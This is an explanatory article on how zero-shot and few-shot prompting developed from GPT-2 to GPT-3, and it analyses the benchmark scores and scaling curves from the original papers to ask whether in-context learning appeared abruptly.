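# Zero-shot and few-shot learning from GPT-2 to GPT-3: how abruptly did it arrive?

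## What are zero-shot and few-shot learning?

Zero-shot and few-shot learning are ways to have a language model do a task without training it on that task. In zero-shot learning, the user describes the task in words and the model attempts it. In few-shot learning, the user also includes some solved examples in the same text as the question. Two OpenAI models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, did much to make both terms common. GPT-2, released in 2019, could do some language tasks this way, but mostly badly. GPT-3, released in 2020, could do many more, a few of them about as well as systems trained for those tasks. The two models have nearly the same design, but GPT-3 is more than a hundred times larger. Whether the ability arrived suddenly between them depends on how it is measured and what counts as sudden.

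### Predicting the next token

The university textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model does this by assigning a probability to every possible next word. After "so long and thanks for", a decent model gives "all" a high probability and "of" a very low one. To produce text, the computer picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats. In practice, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text the user supplies is called the prompt. The most text the model can take into account at once is its context window, which is 1,024 tokens for GPT-2 and 2,048 for GPT-3.

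A neural network computes these probabilities using a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training compares the network's predictions with the tokens that actually came next, then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made those tokens more probable. One such round of shifts is called a gradient update. People usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters, which is about 1.5 billion for GPT-2 and 175 billion for GPT-3.

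How good is a model at prediction? If it gave the actual next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p. That comes to 0 for a certain and correct prediction, 0.69 for a probability of one half, and 4.6 for one in a hundred. Averaging over a test text of N tokens gives the model's loss, and perplexity is the same quantity in another form:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens)

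perplexity = e^loss

A model that always spread its probability evenly over 20 tokens, including the correct one, would have a loss of about 3.0 and a perplexity of 20. Lower is better for both. Researchers sometimes average per word or per character instead of per token, so two perplexities are comparable only if they use the same unit. The test text must also be new to the model, because, as Jurafsky and Martin warn, perplexity comes out far too low if the text was in the training data.

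### The usual method in 2018 and 2019

In 2018, the standard way to get a translation or an answer to a question from a language model took two stages, pre-training and fine-tuning. OpenAI's first GPT model is an example. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues first pre-trained a network to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books. This stage needs only raw text. They then fine-tuned the network for each task by adding a small output layer and continuing training on a dataset of questions paired with correct answers.

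The fine-tuned models beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 tasks, and three passes through the labelled data were usually enough. But the datasets were large, ranging from about 5,700 labelled examples for a test of sentence similarity to about 550,000 for a test of whether one sentence follows from another. On a smaller dataset for this second kind of test, with 2,490 examples, the model reached only 56% accuracy, compared with 61.7% for an older system.

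In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) raised three objections to this method. First, every new task requires a new labelled dataset, which is hard to collect for something like critiquing a short story. Second, a large model trained on a narrow dataset may learn accidental regularities in it, so that its benchmark score exaggerates its real ability. Third, people usually need only an instruction or a couple of examples to start a new task.

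### One task in four forms

Brown and colleagues used the task of translating the English word "cheese" into French to contrast fine-tuning with three alternatives. The versions below keep their format but use other word pairs as examples.

Fine-tuning:

```
the black cat => le chat noir     [update the parameters]
bread => pain                     [update the parameters]
... thousands more pairs ...      [update the parameters]

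cheese =>
```

Zero-shot:

```
Translate English to French:
cheese =>
```

One-shot:

```
Translate English to French:
the black cat => le chat noir
cheese =>
```

Few-shot:

```
Translate English to French:
the black cat => le chat noir
bread => pain
good evening => bonsoir
cheese =>
```

| Form | Solved examples | Where the examples go | Do the parameters change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Thousands to hundreds of thousands | Training data | Yes |
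| Zero-shot | None | – | No |
| One-shot | 1 | Prompt | No |
| Few-shot | Typically 10 to 100 | Prompt | No |

Fine-tuning changes the model, while zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot learning leave it unchanged, so nothing from the prompt remains once the user deletes it. A zero-shot prompt contains no examples to learn from. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the zero-shot method involves no "learning" in the traditional sense, though the name is still used.

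The context window limits the number of few-shot examples, because the examples and the question must fit into it together. In their translation tests, Brown and colleagues used 64 sentence pairs, each joined by an equals sign, which filled a page or two. They usually drew their examples at random from the task's training set, so few-shot learning still needs some labelled data, though far less than fine-tuning. It also avoids updating the model's parameters. In *Scaling, Prompting and Few-Shot Learning*, a lecture for students at the University of Edinburgh, Lapata points out that computing updates for 175 billion parameters is extremely expensive.

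Zero-shot is the hardest of these settings, and it is sometimes unfair. Brown and colleagues cite the request to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash", which would leave a person unsure what columns to include. A single example clears up most of this confusion, and they note that people who hire online workers commonly provide one.

### Why a text predictor can do a task at all

Nothing in the training of GPT-2 or GPT-3 singled out translation as a goal. The explanation that OpenAI's researchers offered starts from a piece of notation. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the GPT-2 paper, describe a system for one task as an estimate of p(output | input), the probability of each possible output given the input. A system for many tasks needs to know which one to do, so it must estimate

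p(output | input, task)

Engineers had often supplied the "task" part through the design of the network, for instance with a separate component for each task. But one can also write the task in words before the input. The task and input then form a single text, and a language model is already built to predict what comes next in a text. For example, "fromage" is both the right translation of "cheese" and a likely next word after "Translate English to French: cheese =>".

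The right continuation is likely only if the training text contained something similar. Radford and colleagues found such text in the web pages they used to train GPT-2, including many passages where a writer quotes a French phrase and then explains it in English. In one, someone says they dislike the word "perfume" and prefer "parfum". Jurafsky and Martin explain question answering in the same way. The web is full of lists of questions, each followed by its answer, so after a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species* and the cue "A:", the most probable word is "Charles", and after that "Darwin".

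The GPT-2 paper also makes a more formal argument. A translation exercise can be written as one sequence, with an instruction followed by the English text and then the French text. Supervised training scores the model only on the French text, while language-model training scores it on every token. A model that predicts every token as well as possible therefore also predicts the French text as well as possible, without anyone having to mark it as the answer.

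The weak point of this argument is the phrase "as well as possible". Radford and colleagues called this a "slightly toy setting" and said that the real problem is whether training gets close to that optimum in practice. In their preliminary experiments, sufficiently large models learned several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with explicit supervision. They speculated that a model "with sufficient capacity" would begin to infer and perform the tasks that appear in ordinary web text, because doing so improves its predictions. The argument leaves open how much capacity is sufficient, so it is equally compatible with slow improvement and with a threshold.

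### In-context learning, and a change of names

Brown and colleagues describe the process as two nested loops. The outer loop is pre-training, in which gradient updates slowly change the parameters over billions of tokens and the model acquires a broad set of skills. The inner loop, which they call "in-context learning," takes place while the trained model processes a single sequence. During this loop, the parameters stay fixed, and only the network's temporary internal values depend on the sequence.

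There is reason to expect pretraining, the outer loop, to produce in-context learning, the inner loop, because a single document often repeats the same small task. On a page of ten worked sums, for example, a model that can use the first nine will predict the tenth better. Brown and colleagues meant the term "in-context learning" to cover both learning a new task from the prompt and recognising one from training.

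"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, notes in a footnote that giving a model a task through its prompt had sometimes been called "zero-shot transfer", and that this term was ambiguous. The method was "zero-shot" in that it involved no gradient updates, but the prompt often contained solved examples. The paper therefore distinguishes zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot by the number of examples in the prompt.

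The GPT-2 paper reports all its task results as zero-shot, but for translation Radford and colleagues put example pairs of English and French sentences into the prompt, and for factual questions they put in example questions with answers. In the conference version of the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues say such cases are better described as one-shot or few-shot. So few-shot prompting was already in use before 2020, though the name and the systematic study of it were new that year. GPT-2's "zero-shot" translation score therefore comes from roughly the same method as GPT-3's few-shot score, and comparing it with GPT-3's zero-shot score gives GPT-2 an advantage.

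Some later papers define in-context learning more broadly, and others more narrowly. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) counts any case where earlier text substantially lowers the loss on later text, including following an instruction and even working out what a pronoun refers to. On this definition quite modest language models learn in context, so it makes more sense to ask how fast the ability grew than when it arrived. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024), by contrast, presents in-context learning as "a new kind of learning" that emerged in models beyond hundreds of billions of parameters. That is hard to reconcile with the GPT-2 prompts just described, unless the term is reserved for in-context learning that works well.

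### Reading a scaling curve

Much of the evidence on this question comes from scaling curves, which plot performance against model size. For the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. On an ordinary axis, seven of the eight would fall in the leftmost 8%. Researchers therefore use a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 billion parameters is as wide as the step from 10 to 100 billion.

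A straight line on such a plot means a fixed gain for each multiplication of size. Radford and colleagues called the gains they saw in GPT-2 "log-linear", which is this pattern:

score = a + b × log₁₀(parameters)

Say b is 10 points. Going from 1 to 10 billion parameters then buys 10 points for 9 billion extra parameters, and going from 10 to 100 billion buys another 10 points for 90 billion. Steady progress on the plot is sharply diminishing returns per parameter. It can also add up to a lot. GPT-3 has about 113 times as many parameters as GPT-2, so this imaginary score would rise by some 20 points between them without a bend anywhere in the line. (For loss, the typical pattern is a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.)

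The uneven spacing of the GPT-3 models can also make steady improvement look like a leap. From the second to the seventh, each model is roughly 1.7 to 3 times the size of the one before, but the eighth is more than 13 times the size of the seventh, which has 13 billion parameters. If a score rose by a steady 10 points with each tenfold increase in size, the early steps would add between 2 and 5 points each and the last would add 11. The scores would seem to leap at the end of a table, but they would form a straight line when plotted against size on a logarithmic scale. If there really is a leap between the last two models on some task, there is no way to tell from these models where between 13 and 175 billion parameters it happens.

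### Three senses of "abrupt"

People who call the arrival of few-shot learning abrupt may have any of three things in mind.

An ability appears abruptly with model size if smaller models perform near chance and somewhat larger ones perform clearly above chance. Researchers call this an emergent ability. They can check for it by comparing models that differ in little except size, such as the eight in the GPT-3 paper.

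An ability arrives abruptly by date if a single advance brings as much progress as several earlier years did. Identifying such a jump, called a discontinuity, requires a record of what the best models from all laboratories could do beforehand. GPT-2 alone is a poor baseline for GPT-3 because other laboratories had trained models of 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters by early 2020. GPT-3 was about a hundred times the size of GPT-2, but only about ten times the size of the largest comparable model before it.

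An ability is abrupt in perception if people's opinion of it changes quickly. The evidence for such a change is what people wrote and did at the time, and benchmark scores can't replace it.

An invented case shows how much the three can differ. Suppose that translation programs score 20, 30, 40 and 50 points at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 million parameters. Each tenfold increase adds 10 points, so nothing is abrupt by size. Laboratories increase the size of their programs tenfold every three years, and by 2004 they have reached 10 million parameters and 30 points. In 2005 one laboratory with an unusual budget goes directly to 1,000 million and scores 50. That is six years of progress in one, which is abrupt by date. The laboratory publishes the result in a conference paper. A few hundred specialists read it, and most find it unsurprising because the score is what they would expect from a program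 of that size. Then in 2008 a company puts the same program on a free website, and newspapers report that computers have learned to translate overnight.

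## What could GPT-2 do without training for the task?

GPT-2 could answer questions about a passage roughly as well as some systems trained to do so. It could also summarise, translate and answer trivia questions, but badly. The idea of using a text predictor for such tasks was not new in February 2019. Four papers from the previous two years had each developed part of it, and the GPT-2 paper cites all four.

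### Four precursors

In the earliest of the four, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) in 82 million Amazon reviews. The training used no labels for whether a review was favourable, but one of the network's 4,096 internal units tracked this. Applying a cut-off value to that unit sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.3% accuracy, slightly better than a strong system trained on labelled reviews. Using all 4,096 units raised accuracy only to 92.9%. This was not quite zero-shot, since choosing the cut-off takes some labelled reviews. The network was also specialised, and did poorly on a test built from descriptions of pictures and videos, which look nothing like product reviews.

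In 2018, Radford and colleagues tested the first GPT model without labelled examples, in a short analysis near the end of their paper on it. To judge whether a comment on a film was positive or negative, they added "very" to the end and checked which of those two words the model gave the higher probability of coming next. For exam questions, they picked the answer to which the model gave the highest average probability per token. Performance on the four tasks they tried rose steadily during pre-training. Their plot follows models through training, so it can't show what happens as models get larger. Their hypothesis, which they later tested on GPT-2, was that a language model learns to do tasks because that helps it predict text.

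McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018), in *The Natural Language Decathlon*, contributed the idea of naming the task in ordinary language. They rewrote ten tasks as questions about a text, such as "What is the translation from English to German?", and trained one network on labelled data for all ten. The network was then tested on a dataset it had not seen, where it had to decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. It scored 62% with no further training and 87% after fine-tuning. It could also classify reviews as "happy" or "angry" instead of the "positive" or "negative" it had trained on, with only a small loss of accuracy. But the new tasks closely resembled the old ones, and the network had needed hundreds of thousands of labelled examples.

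The fourth precursor concerned common sense. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader can resolve only by knowing something about the world. One example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, replaced "it" with each candidate in turn and had a language model score the two results. In the version that usually worked better, they compared only the words after the substitution:

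P(is too big | The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy)

P(is too big | The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the suitcase)

The candidate with the higher probability is the answer. A combination of 14 language models got 63.7% of 273 schemas right this way. The previous best was 52.8%, hardly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Trinh and Le's choice of training text helped somewhat, since four of the 14 models learned from about a million web documents chosen because their wording overlapped with the test questions, though not with the answers.

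### WebText and the four models

Radford and colleagues took a format from the decathlon, in which the task, the input and the output form one sequence of words. The two most ambitious attempts to train one system on many tasks had used 10 and 17 pairs of a dataset and an objective. They reasoned that for a system learning how to do tasks in general, each pair is a single example, and machine learning usually needs hundreds or thousands. Building that many datasets by hand seemed very difficult, so they searched for text in which people were already doing the tasks.

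GPT-2's developers trained it on WebText, a dataset they built by collecting every page linked from a Reddit post with a score of at least 3, on the theory that someone had found the page worth reading. After removing duplicates, they had slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 GB of text. They left out Wikipedia because many test datasets draw on it. They decided against Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, because much of it is unintelligible and they didn't want to select pages from it to suit a particular test, which Trinh and Le had done.

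The GPT-2 paper prints six passages from WebText that show what a "natural demonstration" of translation between French and English looks like. One writer gives a French sentence and puts "I'm not a fool" after it in square brackets. A news story quotes a Canadian politician in French and continues with "which translates as". Another page translates a French question into English twice, once normally and once word for word. The passages have no common format, and none of their writers meant to teach translation. In five of the six, the French comes before the English.

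Radford and colleagues trained four models on this text, with 117, 345, 762 and 1,542 million parameters. The smallest is the same size as the first GPT, and they use the name GPT-2 only for the largest. The largest is about 13 times the size of the smallest, which is a rather narrow range for judging a trend, but all four models share the same data and nearly the same design.

### The scores

GPT-2 set records on seven of eight tests of plain text prediction. The results below come from tasks that people would recognise as tasks.

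| Task | Measure | GPT-2 | Simple comparison | Best system then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | F1 | 55 | – | close to the human score of 89 |
| Summaries of news articles | average ROUGE | 21.4 | 21.0 (three random sentences) | 32.8 |
| English to French | BLEU | 5 | slightly higher (word-by-word dictionary) | – |
| French to English | BLEU | 11.5 | – | 33.5 (without translated pairs) |
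| Trivia (Natural Questions) | exact match | 4.1% | 1.0% (commonest answer for the type of question) | 30–50% |
| Winograd schemas | accuracy | 70.7% | 50% (guessing) | 63.7% |

CoQA was the strongest result among the tasks that require GPT-2 to write something. The prompt contained a passage, the conversation about it so far, and the next question, followed by "A:". F1 measures how far the words of the model's answer overlap with those of a human answer. Precision is the share of the model's words that are in the human answer, recall is the share of the human's words that are in the model's, and

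F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the human answer is "Olympia, Greece" and the model's is "Greece", precision is 1, recall is 0.5, and F1 is 0.67. Researchers usually multiply F1 by 100. A true answer can score zero. One passage describes the route of the Olympic torch in 2008, and the final question is whether the torchbearers climbed any mountains. GPT-2 answered "Everest", which is true but shares no words with the human answers, "yes" and "unknown".

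GPT-2's F1 of 55 equalled or beat three of the four baseline systems, all of which had trained on more than 127,000 questions with answers. That is impressive for a model with no such training, but when Radford and colleagues read its answers, they found that it often relied on simple rules, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the passage. About 15% of the news passages were also in WebText, and the model scored about 3 points higher on those. The researchers estimated that this overlap had raised the overall result by 0.5 to 1 point.

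To get a summary from GPT-2, the researchers put "TL;DR:" after a news article. People online often write this abbreviation of "too long; didn't read" before a short version of a long post. GPT-2 then generated 100 tokens, and the researchers kept the first three sentences. ROUGE counts the single words, word pairs and longer word sequences that a summary shares with one written by a person, and the table gives the average of the three scores. By this average, GPT-2 barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article, and on word pairs alone it scored lower than they did. Copying the article's first three sentences scored 31.6. GPT-2's output read like summaries but got details wrong, such as how many cars were in a crash or whether a logo was on a hat or a shirt.

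Without the "TL;DR:" cue, GPT-2's average score fell by 6.4 points to 15.0, well below the score for random sentences. The article and the parameters were the same in both cases, so a few characters of text had changed what the model was doing. This is good evidence that a prompt can select a task, even when the model does the task poorly.

GPT-2's ability to translate surprised Radford and colleagues, because they had tried to remove every non-English page from its training data, WebText. A language detector found about 10 MB of French, which is one part in 4,000 of WebText and about 1/500 of what researchers normally used to train a translation system without pairs of translated sentences. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU translating English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word using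 an automatically compiled dictionary. It scored 11.5 translating French into English, ahead of several 2017 systems that had also learned without translated pairs. Radford and colleagues attribute the higher score into English to GPT-2's strong command of the language.

The samples give a better idea of what 11.5 BLEU means. One French sentence says that a free hernia operation would allow a man to work again. In GPT-2's translation, the "operation gratuity" that someone had promised him "would not allow him to travel". The model translated *gratuite* (free) as "gratuity" and *travailler* (to work) as "travel", and added a "not". When asked to translate the English version of the sentence into French, it produced French phrases about how a hernia functions and repeated them.

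Natural Questions consists of questions that people typed into Google. GPT-2 had to answer them without a passage to consult, and an answer counted only if it exactly matched an accepted one. It got 4.1% right, while systems that could look things up in documents got 30 to 50%. Alec Radford, the paper's first author, tried 100 of the questions under the same conditions and got 17 right by his own slightly generous count. GPT-2's probabilities were at least a fair guide to whether its answers were correct. On the 1% of questions where it was most confident, it got 63.1% right. Of its 30 most confident answers, 22 were correct. Its eight mistakes there included naming California as the largest American state and Montana as the state on Montana's western border.

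The Winograd result is of a different kind. The researchers used the substitution method of Trinh and Le, so GPT-2 never had to produce an answer, only to give the right sentence a higher probability than the wrong one. Its 70.7% beat their record by 7 points, and one model did it without training text chosen for the test. People score above 92%, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post that announced GPT-2. With only 273 schemas, 7 points is 19 sentences, and the standard error on a score like this is almost 3 points. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Leaked answers explain little of it, because Radford and colleagues found only one schema whose answer the training text gave away. (The benchmark did not last much longer. By 2022 there was a paper called *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022).)

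### Few-shot prompts under a zero-shot name

The summaries and the Winograd scores are zero-shot in today's sense, but the translations and trivia answers are not, because their prompts contained solved examples. Radford and colleagues explain that the sentence pairs helped the model infer that it should translate, and that the sample trivia questions and answers showed it the short style of answer that Natural Questions requires.

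CoQA is a mixed case between zero-shot and few-shot. Its prompts contained no solved examples from other passages, but from the second question of a conversation onwards, they included every earlier question about the same passage, with its answer. These showed the model the format and usual length of an answer.

A NeurIPS reviewer of Brown and colleagues' paper wrote in 2020 that their prompting method was "not novel", since GPT-2 had used the same mechanism. OpenAI had already written in its 2019 announcement of GPT-2 that it got its results on these tasks "simply by prompting the trained model in the right way". But GPT-2's developers did not study the effect of the examples in the prompt. They do not report how many pairs the translation prompt contained, and they did not compare one pair with ten or run the test with none. The only part of a prompt they removed to test its effect was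 "TL;DR:", which is a cue, not an example.

So we can't tell from the paper how much GPT-2 gained from its examples. Without them, it might have continued the English text and scored nothing, or an instruction might have worked just as well. We also can't tell whether the larger models made better use of examples than the smaller ones, which we would need to know to say how quickly in-context learning grew.

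### Did the scores rise smoothly with size?

The GPT-2 paper's abstract claims that performance improves log-linearly with model size, based on four models per task. Its discussion is more cautious, describing the task results as "much noisier" than earlier findings about how prediction improves with size.

On the Children's Book Test, for which the paper lists every score, accuracy levels off as the models get larger. The model has to choose which of ten words is missing from a passage in a children's book. When the missing word is a common noun, the four models score 87.7%, 92.4%, 93.5% and 93.3%, from smallest to largest. Most of the improvement comes between the first two models. People score 96%, so the larger models had little room to improve.

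Scores on Natural Questions may instead curve upward as models grow. The smallest model did no better than the 1.0% that comes from always giving the most common answer to each type of question. GPT-2 answered 5.3 times as many questions correctly, which puts the smallest model at about 0.8%. On a strict reading, that makes answering trivia an emergent ability, though the rise was only about 3 percentage points over a thirteenfold increase in size. A straight line through those two scores, plotted against the logarithm of model size, would reach only about 10% at the size of GPT-3. Two points, one of them at the floor, are weak evidence for a trend, but someone reading the paper in 2019 had no obvious reason to expect a much higher score.

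Radford and colleagues wrote that on question answering and translation, language models "only begin to outperform trivial baselines when they ...", and they thought there must be many practical tasks on which GPT-2 was still no better than random. They considered its zero-shot performance suggestive as research but "still far from use-able". Brown and colleagues agreed a year later, calling GPT-2's results "far inferior to fine-tuning".

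OpenAI expected scores on these tasks to rise further with more computing power and data. But the next experiment it described in the GPT-2 paper was more conventional. It planned to fine-tune the model on labelled datasets, including those of the decathlon, and see how well it performed.

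## How did few-shot performance change with size in GPT-3?

On most established benchmarks, few-shot scores rose fairly steadily with model size. The rise was, if anything, less steep in the last step, to 175 billion parameters, than in earlier ones. On average, examples in the prompt helped larger models more, but tasks differ so much that the average doesn't predict individual results well. Some of the improvement since GPT-2 was unrelated to model size.

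### The experiment

OpenAI had planned to fine-tune GPT-2 next, but the experiment Brown and colleagues published in May 2020 involved no fine-tuning. Earlier work had found that loss falls smoothly as language models grow. Brown and colleagues thought it plausible that in-context learning would improve just as strongly, and they built a series of models of different sizes to test this.

The eight models have 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. The name GPT-3, used alone, means the largest. The larger models have more layers (96 in the largest, 12 in the smallest) and wider ones, but the design is otherwise the same. Each model was trained on 300 billion tokens from the same mixture of text. For a fixed amount of text, training computation is about proportional to model size, so the largest model needed roughly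 1,400 times as much as the smallest. A plot of score against size in this experiment therefore also shows how score changes with computation.

As earlier work predicted, loss continued to follow a power law, with at most a slight departure, when computation increased a hundredfold beyond the range previously studied.

Brown and colleagues then gave all eight models the same tests zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot. The number of solved examples in a few-shot prompt, K, varied by task. More examples usually helped, but not always, so where a task had both a development set (labelled questions for tuning a system) and a test set, they tried a few values of K on the development set and used the best one on the test set. K was 5 for CoQA, 32 for each task in the SuperGLUE collection, 64 for trivia and translation, and 100 for the science questions in OpenBookQA. Some few-shot scores therefore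 depended on more labelled data than the prompt contained, because choosing K also took labelled questions.

In multiple-choice tests the models wrote nothing. As with the first GPT, the researchers usually took the option with the highest probability per token as the answer. Comparing total probabilities would have favoured short options, because each extra token multiplies in another probability below 1. On three datasets they got better results from a different correction:

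score(option) = P(option | question) / P(option | "Answer:")

This penalises options that are likely whatever the question. Suppose the question is what candle makers get from bees. "Water" has a probability of 2% after the question and 4% after "Answer:" alone, so it scores 0.5. "Wax" has a probability of 1% after the question and 0.1% after "Answer:" alone, so it scores 10 and is chosen.

For tasks that required free-text answers, the program kept the four most promising partial answers at each step and returned the best complete one. The researchers scored that answer by F1, BLEU or exact match, depending on which was standard for the dataset.

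### The scores at eight sizes

SuperGLUE has eight language-understanding tasks, such as answering yes-or-no questions about a passage and working out what a pronoun refers to. TriviaQA is a set of general-knowledge questions, which the models had to answer without looking anything up. These scores come from Brown and colleagues' full published results. "Gain" is the few-shot score minus the zero-shot score.

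| Parameters | SuperGLUE zero-shot | SuperGLUE few-shot | Gain | TriviaQA zero-shot | TriviaQA few-shot | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 40.6 | 50.2 | 9.6 | 4.2 | 7.0 | 2.8 |
| 350M | 47.4 | 56.2 | 8.8 | 7.6 | 16.3 | 8.7 |
| 760M | 46.8 | 56.8 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 26.5 | 12.5 |
| 1.3B | 49.6 | 60.0 | 10.4 | 19.7 | 32.1 | 12.4 |
| 2.7B | 50.1 | 64.3 | 14.2 | 31.3 | 42.3 | 11.0 |
| 6.7B | 52.3 | 63.6 | 11.3 | 38.7 | 51.6 | 12.9 |
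| 13B | 54.4 | 66.9 | 12.5 | 41.8 | 57.5 | 15.7 |
| 175B | 58.2 | 73.2 | 15.0 | 64.3 | 71.2 | 6.9 |

The largest GPT-3 model's few-shot results were respectable on SuperGLUE and excellent on TriviaQA. It scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE's official test questions. BERT-Large, an older and much smaller model fine-tuned on 125,000 labelled examples, scored 69.0, and the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 71.2%, above the 68.0% of a fine-tuned system that could search 21 million documents.

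The last row of the table looks like a leap, especially for TriviaQA, but the last step in size is also by far the longest. To compare steps fairly, divide the rise in score by the logarithm of the rise in size:

points per tenfold increase = (later score − earlier score) / log₁₀(later size / earlier size)

The few-shot SuperGLUE score rose by 16.7 points between 125 million and 13 billion parameters, or 8.3 points per tenfold increase in size. Between 13 and 175 billion it rose by 6.3 points, or 5.6 per tenfold increase. Few-shot gains per tenfold increase also shrank on TriviaQA (from 25 points to 12), Natural Questions (from 9.6 to 7.9), the harder Winograd-style test Winogrande (from 9.3 to 6.8), and HellaSwag, which asks for the best ending to a story or a set of instructions (from 19 to 7). Gains have to shrink as scores approach 100%, which may explain some of this, but the Natural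 Questions score was still at 30%.

One exception is RTE, a SuperGLUE task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Guessing gets about half the answers right, and the six smallest models' few-shot scores fluctuated between 47% and 56%. Scores then reached 61% at 13 billion parameters and 73% at 175 billion.

Translation into English improved most sharply between the two smallest models. With 64 example pairs in the prompt, the smallest model scored 5.0 BLEU from French, and the next, with 350 million parameters, scored 25.5. Scores then rose gradually to 39.2 for the largest model. Translation from German and Romanian followed the same pattern. If there is a threshold for few-shot translation, it is well below the size of GPT-2.

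### An average that bends upward

A chart in the paper's introduction shows the average of 42 accuracy scores at each model size. Zero-shot accuracy rises steadily with size, and few-shot accuracy rises faster. Brown and colleagues warn that the chart is not "a rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself", and its shape depends heavily on which tests it includes.

The full results list 41 tests under plain accuracy, so an average over those should come close to the chart. Fifteen of the 41 are arithmetic problems and letter puzzles that OpenAI made up for the paper. Separating them from the other 26 gives these few-shot averages:

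| Few-shot accuracy (%) | 125M | 1.3B | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 41 tests | 25 | 33 | 43 | 57 |
| The 15 made-up tests | 1 | 3 | 16 | 44 |
| The other 26 tests | 39 | 50 | 59 | 65 |

The average over all 41 tests rose by growing amounts as the model got larger: 8 points, then 10, then 14. This acceleration came entirely from the made-up tests, the arithmetic and letter puzzles, which are also where the case for sudden jumps is strongest. On the remaining tests, which other researchers had devised, the average gained 11 points, then 9, then 6, so returns were diminishing even on a logarithmic scale.

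### Did examples help larger models more?

Brown and colleagues observed that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores often grows with model size, "perhaps suggesting" that larger models are better at learning from a prompt. The average gap across the 26 tests supports this observation. It grew gradually, from 2.7 points at 125 million parameters to 5.0 at 1.3 billion, 7.4 at 13 billion and 9.0 at 175 billion.

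On SuperGLUE, the gain went from 9.6 to 15.0 points, with a dip after 2.7 billion parameters. But one of the eight tasks, WiC, distorts these figures. The task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and the zero-shot score is 0.00% at every size. Answering "yes" every time would score about 50%, so the zeros probably reflect something in the zero-shot set-up that kept the models from giving a valid answer, rather than their ability. This lowers every zero-shot average, and so inflates every gain, by about 6 points. Without WiC, the gain is smaller but grows proportionally more, from about 4 points in the smallest model to about 9 in the largest.

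On TriviaQA, however, the gain from adding examples shrank between the two largest models, from 15.7 points at 13 billion parameters to 6.9 at 175 billion. The largest model had less room to improve, since it already got 64.3% right with no examples, but that doesn't fully explain the smaller gain. Adding examples also removed a smaller share of its zero-shot errors, 19% compared with 27% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

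Other tasks show almost every possible pattern:

| Few-shot gain (points) | 125M | 1.3B | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 3.7 | 15.0 | 25.3 | 27.1 |
| Natural Questions | 1.1 | 5.3 | 13.2 | 15.3 |
| Winogrande | −0.7 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 7.5 |
| CoQA | −3.4 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| HellaSwag | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 3.2 | 28.0 | 14.8 | 18.0 |

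GPT-3's scores on HellaSwag rose from about 34% to 79% as model size increased, but including examples in the prompt made almost no difference at any size. So a model can get much better at a task without getting better at learning it from the prompt.

The French row shows why the gain from examples can mislead. It was largest at 1.3 billion parameters because that model scored only 3.1 BLEU zero-shot, with just an instruction, compared with 31.1 when it also had examples. The model could evidently translate, but the instruction alone didn't get it to. The zero-shot score rose to 20.6 at 2.7 billion parameters, fell to 15.1 at 6.7 billion, and rose to 21.8 at 13 billion. Brown and colleagues describe a smooth trend of improvement across all language pairs and all three settings, which is a fair description of few-shot translation but not of zero-shot.

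A large gain from zero-shot to few-shot may mean that a model learned a lot from its examples, or only that it misunderstood the instruction without them. Brown and colleagues similarly suspected that the style of the questions or answers in WebQuestions and Natural Questions may have been unfamiliar to the model until it saw examples. Growth in the average gain is therefore weaker evidence about learning than it appears.

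### The objection that the average hides too much

Within days of the GPT-3 paper's release, nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger who had used GPT-2 extensively, published a critique titled *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*. One complaint was that the SuperGLUE score improved with the first example and was then "a pretty flat line". The published scores mostly support this. At 175 billion parameters, the first example raised the average by 10.7 points and the other 31 added 4.3. About 6 of those 10.7 points come from one task, WiC, where accuracy rose from zero to 48.6%, the level of guessing.

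In the discussion that followed, nostalgebraist objected more broadly that the slow, steady rise in the average "masks the great across-task variance". Loss falls smoothly and predictably with size, but few-shot scores on individual tasks follow many different patterns. Some tasks, including Winogrande and many of the translation tests, show an encouraging trend. On others, the curve is nearly flat by 175 billion parameters and still far below what fine-tuning achieves.

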